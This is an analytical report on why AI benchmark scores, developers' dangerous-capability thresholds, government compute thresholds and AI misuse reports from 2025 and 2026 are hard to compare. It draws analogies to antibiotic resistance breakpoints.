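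Mozilla avoided the jumps by fitting a trend. It used data on the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as those the best open-weight models could. Task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the gap is 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. If the doubling time were four months, the same difference in ability would be a gap of 3.2 months.

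### When indices disagree about the leaders

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. But Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch gave both models tasks from its own daily work, GPT-6.2 Astra met an average of 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2.

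The work tasks include designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Epoch's staff mark the results by hand, whereas most benchmarks contain tasks that a computer can mark. Hong and colleagues found that models do better when a task is clearly defined. Two models can be equally good at such tasks but differ in judgement.

Chance may also have contributed. In the October round, Epoch used only 11 tasks and gave each model one attempt at each, so a couple of bad results could shift the average a lot. The earlier versions of the same two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65% in that round. Repeating the November tasks several times would help show whether one model is much better at office work.

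The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for a test of what AI still cannot do, but removing a task that models pass lowers their average. This is one reason the 65% score should not be read as the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. Hong and colleagues also say that every task would have needed revision.

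A model's index score can also change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October, Epoch AI listed them at 169 and 166, although neither model had changed. Epoch had probably added new results. The index also mixes test setups, because Epoch runs some benchmarks itself with the same settings for every model and takes results for others from outside leaderboards.

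Artificial Analysis replaces some of the tests in its Intelligence Index between editions. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* criticizes many comparisons published in September for using an outdated edition, in which Fable 5.1 clearly won by 66 to 61. Both models scored 53 on the current edition. Someone who saw 66 for Fable 5.1 and then 65 for the newer Fable 5.2 might think that Anthropic's models had become slightly worse. To avoid this problem, Raschka used a separate index from the same company that has a common scale over time. Replacing the tests resembles changing a breakpoint, except that a laboratory can apply the new breakpoint to an old MIC, while an AI tester has to run the old model again on the new tests.

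### Do the rankings survive?

Scores differ between testers, but there is good evidence that the order of the models stays much the same. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem unrelated, which is why a single index works. Fable 5 lost about 10 points on Mercor's software benchmark after its re-release and still came first, 9.5 points ahead of the next model. Every estimate in the table above also puts open-weight models behind closed ones.

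The reply holds when the models' scores are far apart. If three models would score 30%, 60% and 90% under ideal conditions, a change of scaffold that moves each score up or down by 10 points cannot reorder them. If they would score 86%, 88% and 90%, the same change could easily reorder them. A high correlation between testers' scores across all models, old and new, therefore does not guarantee that the testers will agree on the best few.

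Rankings of the top models often disagree. Lee's figures put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. In November, Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Their benchmark has 206 tasks from the fields they consider most valuable for advanced AI, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and excludes others, such as government and real estate. Someone who weighted the fields differently could get a different winner from the same results.

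Testers agree more on each model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee found GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor weaker than Fable 5.1 in software engineering, and Kan and colleagues later found Astra weak in the same area. A buyer who needs a model for programming would learn more from these findings than from either overall ranking.

Errors that affect some models more than others can distort the ranking even of models whose scores are fairly far apart. Changing the scaffold changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points and GPT-5's by up to 11, so it could change the gap between them. Faulty hosting mostly lowers the scores of open-weight models, and leaked questions raise the scores of models trained on them. Developers and governments also cannot use a ranking to determine whether a model has reached a level that triggers safeguards, because that depends on the score itself.

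## Do AI developers and governments mean the same thing by a dangerous capability?

Even if every tester got the same scores for a model, companies could disagree about whether it is dangerous, because each company sets its own capability thresholds and governments have added others. Help with biological weapons is a good subject for comparison because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it.

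### Three companies, three definitions

The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in effect from July 2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A "known" weapon is one people already know how to make, and a "novel" one would be new.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
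|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Upper threshold | The model can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human help | None |
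| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| What follows | Filters on dangerous requests, wider access for vetted users, and security against theft of the model | Safeguards before release and, at the upper threshold, during development too | A written argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release |

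ConductAtlas, which analyses company policies, is the source for Google's approval step.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have similar users in mind for their lower thresholds. Anthropic's example of basic training is a university degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in the field as a novice. But OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic names no year for its lower threshold and suggests 2023 for its upper one.

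Whether a model crosses the threshold for a dangerous capability can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory step with the tools of 2021, 20% with last year's AI models and 25% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 5 compared with last year's models. If companies always compared a new model with the latest ones, every model could add too little to cross the threshold.

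The companies also focus on different scales of harm. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, which killed millions.

At each company, people weigh the evidence and decide whether a model has passed a threshold. No company has a cutoff as definite as a breakpoint of R > 8 mg/L. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment, and OpenAI follows automated tests with closer study by experts.

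### One score, three responses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, includes a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Experts average 0.221. Suppose each of the three companies had a new model with this score, no other evidence and no safeguards yet.

Anthropic would probably add safeguards. Since 2024 it has looked for a positive case that a model is well below the threshold, and that case is hard to make for a model that scores more than two and a half times as high as experts. Google DeepMind would probably treat the score as an early warning and test further. OpenAI could reasonably argue that answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a novice do it, and that it needs more evidence before calling the model "High".

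OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44% on the same test, twice the expert average, according to the test's developers. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it judged the model to be below High in biology but warned that its models were close to that level. A month later, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the companies were assessing different models and had more evidence than one score, but they clearly placed the burden of proof differently.

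The difference did not last. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI executives said in June 2025 that they expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk level. In July, the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Developers are now more likely to classify the same model differently at their upper thresholds. A model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a known, legally regulated virus without human help would be "Critical" under OpenAI's wording, and the company would need safeguards even while developing it. The same model would stay below Anthropic's upper threshold because the virus is not novel.

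### When nobody can rule it out

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's position relative to the lower threshold in three ways in the same document. In the summary, the company judges that the model has the capability. Later, it says that it is difficult to be fully confident and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier, weaker models as having the capability. After the virology results, it concludes that the model "may" cross the threshold. The safeguards are the same in each case, but a reader counting the models that have crossed the threshold would not know whether to include this one.

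Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in judging risk. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

Laboratories have a similar zone, EUCAST's area of technical uncertainty, where a result is too close to a breakpoint to trust. EUCAST publishes the values in advance, and they usually cover one or two steps on the scale. A laboratory can repeat the test the next day, try another method, or report the more cautious category. The zone for AI models, however, has no published limits, and a model can stay in it for as long as it is on the market.

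Just as a false R can rule out a good drug, an overcautious AI safeguard can hold up a biologist's work by blocking a harmless question. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its later announcement of changes to the safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could serve good or bad purposes.

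In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for the company's weapons threshold, and the company added safeguards while it continued testing. In November 2025, it judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold itself, because the model's information was accurate but generally not complete or novel enough to significantly help an attacker.

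OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

At Anthropic's upper threshold, the evidence comes mostly from expert judgment. For Mythos 5.1, experts in biological and chemical weapons worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. A median from a small panel is weak evidence when experts in the same field disagree by three points on this scale.

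In a second exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included a specialist in plant diseases scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. That looks like evidence that the model can substitute for expertise, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the upper threshold because it rarely produced new ideas, estimated its own accuracy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still applied the wider set of biology safeguards.

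The decision may well be right, but outsiders cannot easily check it. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence, found that most of the case for the decision depends on the model's failures in these human exercises, and asked for tests by third parties. For the next model, released in November, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that this model was also below the threshold, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered" it. Nobody has said how many days would reach the threshold, or whether it can be expressed in days at all.

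### Thresholds that moved

All three companies revised their thresholds in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its threshold for AI research by AI models into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It said the purpose was to clarify which abilities would need more than its existing safeguards.

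In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its scale to two levels, High and Critical, so that each level would lead to specific duties. It also removed persuasion from the framework, saying that other policies would cover it, and listed nuclear and radiological risks as areas for research. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds likewise cover only chemical and biological weapons, although its earlier ones included nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold still covers all four types. Anyone comparing "weapons risk" across the companies therefore has to check first which weapons each one means.

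OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* connects this clause with growing competition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse have to provide.

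Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

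Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, the company separated what it would do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It then revised its threshold for AI research in April and July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May.

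### Better evidence or commercial pressure?

A committee that lowers an antibiotic breakpoint because patients did badly is responding to evidence. An AI developer might change its threshold for a dangerous capability for a similar reason, or because the old threshold would have delayed a product. It would probably describe the change as a clarification in either case.

Anthropic gave reasons based on both evidence and competition for the February rewrite. From evidence, it had learned that it is difficult to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that it could not achieve alone. It openly made the competitive argument that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The rewrite mainly changed what the company promises to do at a threshold, rather than where the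 threshold lies.

The May revision is harder to judge. Its stated purpose was "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only if it can replace scarce experts across the whole process, from designing a weapon to using it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that this leaves out other ways a model could help create a novel weapon.

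The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic released Mythos 5 within weeks of the threshold change. It called its decision that the model was below the new threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 would at least have been a close case under the March 2025 wording, which concerned substantial help for state programmes with moderate resources.

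But the revision gave Anthropic little extra freedom. For a model past the upper threshold, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It applied wider protections to Mythos 5 without declaring the threshold crossed, and it blocked nearly all biology questions on the public version. A company trying to avoid the burden of a threshold would hardly have done that. There is no sign that the revision let Anthropic avoid safeguards, though it may have spared the company an awkward announcement.

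The AI research threshold raises a similar question. Anthropic counts it as crossed if, among other things, AI tools plausibly explain a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In July the company clarified that a dramatic speed-up from AI would not count if other factors slowed progress and the overall rate stayed the same, explaining that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. In November Mowshowitz reported an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times and possibly 3 times. He objected to the company's decision that its new model had not crossed the threshold. Faster research work does not necessarily mean equally faster progress, so the estimate does not prove him right, but it does show that whether a model crosses the threshold can now depend on the exact wording.

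Outsiders can check the order of events, whether the company cites data and whether safeguards became weaker, but they cannot see the discussions or most of the test results. Even privileged access may not settle the matter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used material that Anthropic had not published and concluded that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic requires such a review only when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, so a close decision about biological weapons does not trigger one.

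A declared threshold also does not prove that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters for contractors' conversations. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report.

### What training compute measures

Legislators wanted a threshold that does not depend on a company's judgement, so they chose training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

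For most large language models, multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training tokens and then by six gives a good estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is at nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American ones, though its abilities are the same in both places.

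Training compute has advantages as a threshold. A developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, and it does not depend on prompts, scaffolds or graders. Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models, so compute is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve attention.

Training compute does not measure danger. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly if one was trained on better data or on far more virology. A small model trained on the answers of a large one can gain some of its abilities with little compute. Training compute also leaves out the tools a model can use, how long it may spend on a question, and its safeguards.

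The meaning of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. Anthropic assumes, in an example in its policy, that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in about two years. A model with the same abilities would then fall below the American thresholds without anyone having judged it less dangerous.

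European and American legislators use compute to decide which developers to regulate, and largely let those developers define dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The requirement covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their own thresholds.

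California's law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of casualties. Anthropic explicitly does not use legal definitions of catastrophic risk in its main policy and addresses them in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with tiers for the same four risks as the EU's code. It has risk tiers for nuclear weapons, which the Preparedness Framework treats as a subject for research.

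### The American framework that nobody can read

The US federal government has a threshold too, but outsiders do not know what it is. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing system, and Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without authority under existing law or a new act of Congress.

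The government nevertheless began to intervene that same month. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July, and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The Center for American Progress is on the political left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had also called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. Lawfare, a publication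 on law and national security, agreed in October.

There may be good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, because publishing exact questions about weapons could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But a government can say which ability concerns it, which body decides and what the consequences are without publishing the questions. At present a developer cannot know in advance whether a model will qualify, and another country cannot tell whether an American approval means the same as its own.

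### Should thresholds be allowed to differ?

The case for different thresholds resembles the case for taking local doses into account when setting a breakpoint. A model's danger depends on who uses it and what safeguards it has. A company that serves only vetted laboratories can offer abilities that would be reckless to offer in a free chatbot. Stricter thresholds make sense for a company that publishes a model's weights, because it cannot withdraw them or add a filter later. Having several definitions also limits the harm from one badly written threshold and lets companies learn from each other's mistakes.

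These are good reasons for different safeguards but weaker reasons for defining the ability itself differently. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic assessed their ability once, then chose stricter safeguards for the public version. Bacteriologists likewise keep the ECOFF separate from the clinical breakpoint, which depends on the dose.

Different definitions can also help attackers. If three companies have equally capable models and one sets its threshold higher, an attacker can use that company's model, and the other two companies' caution achieves little. Anthropic wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, and countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid "a race to the bottom".

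Harmonisation could also go wrong. Companies and governments might agree only on what the least cautious of them would accept, and a threshold written into law could go out of date, as the breakpoints on American drug labels did. Even with the same definition, two companies could disagree about whether a virology score of 0.58 meets it, unless they also agreed on what counts as evidence and who has to prove what.

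## Can reports of AI misuse be added up or compared?

Capability scores show what a model can do in a test. To find out what people do with AI, governments and researchers rely on misuse reports from AI developers, security companies, public agencies and the press. These reports have no common unit. Some count accounts, some count groups of attackers and some count companies that lost data, so a total across them would mean nothing.

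### What each source counts

Developers can see misuse of their own products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The unit in its cyberattack cases is the "threat group", which can be one person or a loose collective. The company picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they cannot show which kinds of misuse are common.

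*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), counts accounts instead. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than that, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify. It treats each account as one actor, although one person can open several accounts and several people can share one.

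OpenAI's threat reports mostly count networks, which are groups of accounts that work together. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024. Google organises much of its reporting around the state-backed groups it already tracks, and Microsoft names campaigns whether or not they involve AI. Comparing 40 networks with 832 accounts doesn't show which company has more misuse, because a single network may include dozens of accounts.

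Two public collections of AI incidents include only incidents that someone has reported. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. The monitor's count can rise because AI is causing more harm or because journalists are writing more about AI.

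Some reports are compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

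California's definition of an incident covers catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model and a few similar events. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is so high that most of the frauds and data thefts in Anthropic's report would not meet it. There could therefore be thousands of cases of misuse in a year with no incidents under California's definition.

| Source | Unit | What gets a case in | Delay |
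|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threat report | Threat group | The company finds it notable or new | Up to 9 months |
| Guru and colleagues | Banned account | Enough detail to classify | 2 to 15 months |
| OpenAI's threat reports | Network of accounts | The company decides to publish it | Usually months |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Somebody submits it and an editor accepts it | Days to years |
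| OECD monitor | Incident | Software finds it in the news | Usually days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Harm of a listed kind | 2 to 15 days, to the authority |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Harm or danger of a listed kind | 1 to 15 days, to the authority |

All of these sources lack a denominator. To turn 832 accounts into a rate, a reader would need to know how many accounts were in use and how many of them Anthropic had checked closely enough to notice misuse.

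### One campaign in several reports

In July 2026, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described a Russian espionage campaign that targeted travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's report describes a group that did this with Claude's help, and notes that Microsoft had called the operation CaptiveCrunch. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), a warning from Thailand's computer emergency team, appears to concern the same campaign.

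| Source | Published | What it describes | Dates of activity | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | 27 July | A campaign against public Wi-Fi | Since June | US cities, India, Saudi Arabia |
| Microsoft | 31 July | A campaign by part of a known Russian group | Since early May | Worldwide |
| Anthropic | September | Everything it saw one group do with Claude | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Mainly Ukraine and the rest of Europe |

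Someone who counted each row as a separate case would get three campaigns. The start date also depends on what is being counted. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft dated the campaign from May but had seen AI-assisted operations as early as February. The case could therefore fall in the first quarter of the year in a list of AI misuse and in the second quarter in a list of cyberattacks.

The sources also disagree about who was responsible. The security company ReliaQuest had linked a similar campaign to Russia's military intelligence agency, CPO Magazine reports, while Microsoft blamed a group tied to the foreign intelligence service. Microsoft believes that the two groups use similar tactics but work independently. A count of the groups responsible could therefore give one or two, depending on which attributions are accepted.

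Merging the reports into one entry would lose information, because hotel Wi-Fi was only one part of what Anthropic saw. The company found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations and broken into at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers. It also found a separate theft of over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. The right number for this case is one group, at least three suppliers, more than 20 organisations or an unknown number of hotel guests, depending on what a reader wants to know.

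The gap between units can be much larger. Another case in Anthropic's report concerns criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This break-in is a detail within one case in Anthropic's report, but it could produce about 200 reports in a country where every affected company has to file its own.

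### Two providers with the same amount of misuse

Suppose two AI providers each have 1,000 accounts that people use for crime. The first finds 80% of them and reports 800, while the second finds 20% and reports 200. The first provider seems to have four times as much misuse, but it only finds a larger share of it. If the second provider improves and finds 40%, its count doubles to 400 even though its users' behavior hasn't changed.

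This bias is the opposite of the one in GLASS, where low coverage goes with higher reported resistance. GLASS gives percentages, but an AI provider reports a count, so any misuse the provider fails to detect lowers the figure. A ministry that ranked AI companies by reported misuse would reward the company with the weakest monitoring.

A share of detected cases can still be biased upwards, as in GLASS. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues write that better detection may explain part of the increase, but also that more users were asking for help inside networks they had already broken into.

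Changes in detection and selection could explain the whole increase only if they were large. The study included about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and 1.28 in the second. If the true mix stayed the same, a riskier account's chance of being included, relative to a low-risk account's, must have risen by a factor of about 2.5. That is possible, since Anthropic was improving its detection and the researchers needed detailed records, but it is a large change to attribute to monitoring. The study gives reasonable evidence that the detected cases became more serious. It gives much weaker evidence for its other claim, that more people are using AI for cyberattacks, because a selected group of accounts can't be used to measure the total.

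Stolen access makes counting accounts even harder. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate customer. Another group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A criminal who bought this access might mistakenly tell the police that he had used Claude.

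Some customers also have contracts under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations, so misuse spread over many small requests is hard to notice. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new tool that looks for such patterns while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. The tool entered public testing in November. If many customers adopt it, Anthropic may report more misuse in 2027 simply because it can detect more.

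A count of zero needs the same care. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models for cyberattacks and cites their stronger safeguards as a reason. Those safeguards probably helped, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and misuse that gets past a safeguard may also get past monitoring.

### Models with no provider to watch them

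When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the company that made it receives no record of the requests and has no account to ban, so it cannot count misuse. A company that hosts the model for customers can monitor its own service, but an attacker can avoid hosted services.

The number of criminals that providers report can fall while misuse grows, because providers don't see misuse of models that criminals run on their own machines. If 1,000 criminals use hosted models and providers find half of them, the providers report 500. If there are 2,000 criminals a year later but 1,500 of them have moved to models on their own machines, providers that find half of the remaining 500 report only 250.

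An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, and that older open-weight models were good enough for many of them (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also blames recent attacks on cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. A developer's figures would not reliably include misuse through either route.

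Victims can report these attacks and can see what happened to their systems, but they usually cannot tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

### What happened in autumn 2026?

On 24 November, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Their NCSC post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, drew wide press coverage but included no figure for the rise.

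The agency's account had been different a few weeks earlier. On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) still reported no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September.

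Delay could explain this, because companies need time to discover an attack and investigators need time to recognise a pattern. The statements may also concern different things. The earlier ones were about attacks in general and the last one was about attacks with AI. These invented figures show how AI-assisted attacks can rise without any rise in the total:

| | All attacks | Attacks with AI | Share with AI |
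|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Autumn, if attackers only change their tools | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Autumn, if AI also makes more attacks possible | 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% |

The NCSC's statement is consistent with both the second and third rows. In the second, AI misuse rises sixfold but companies are no more likely to suffer an attack, while in the third their risk doubles.

The agency also counts "nationally significant" incidents. Earlier in 2026 it was handling about four a week, a rate that had been fairly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). This count uses a stable unit, but hundreds of small AI-assisted attacks could occur without changing it.

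Counts of AI-assisted attacks also depend on how investigators recognise AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the tools behind the recent attacks are easy to detect because they try many things quickly, which makes them noisy. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. AI-assisted attacks could then become more common while investigators recognise fewer of them.

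Japan has much better figures, but they count leaks of personal data rather than AI misuse. Companies there must report a leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. There were fewer than 200 a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October.

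Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September figure at 303 reports. That is about 10 a day, compared with 52 a day in early October, a fivefold increase within weeks. But these figures count reports by companies, and *Double Trouble* notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. At September's rate, 16 days would have brought about 162 reports, so about 668 were extra. Four attacks on the scale of the ShinyHunters break-in would be enough to produce them.

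There is no evidence that shared suppliers are the whole explanation, and the monthly figures had been rising since July. But they are a factor, and in December, Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reported a surge in this kind of leak. The figures also reflect when leaks were discovered, so some of October's leaks may have begun months earlier if news of the first attacks led companies to check their systems.

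The headline figure of 260 million people is even harder to interpret. It is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once, so it is too high as a count of people. It is also too low as a count of leaked records because it leaves out financial and telecommunications companies.

As for AI, *Double Trouble* reports only a belief that it helped in many of the attacks. To turn the 830 reports into a rate of AI misuse, the commission would have to know:

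- how many separate attacks lay behind them, and when each one took place
- which attackers had used AI, by a rule that investigators apply to every case
- how many attacks leaked no personal data and so never had to be reported
- whether companies had become more likely to discover and report a leak
- what to divide by, such as the number of companies at risk or the number of all attacks

Japan's regulator could establish the first from its own files by asking each company whether the leak began at a supplier. The second is much harder to establish, because the evidence is often on the attacker's computer.

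A third source from the same autumn gives a smaller increase. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey in which 16 security companies reported 30% to 100% more breaches than a year before. Many blamed AI, though not all agreed. These companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But some were so busy that they turned victims away, and a company that can handle only 50 cases will report 50 whether 60 or 600 victims call. A victim who calls three companies before finding help could also be counted by all three.

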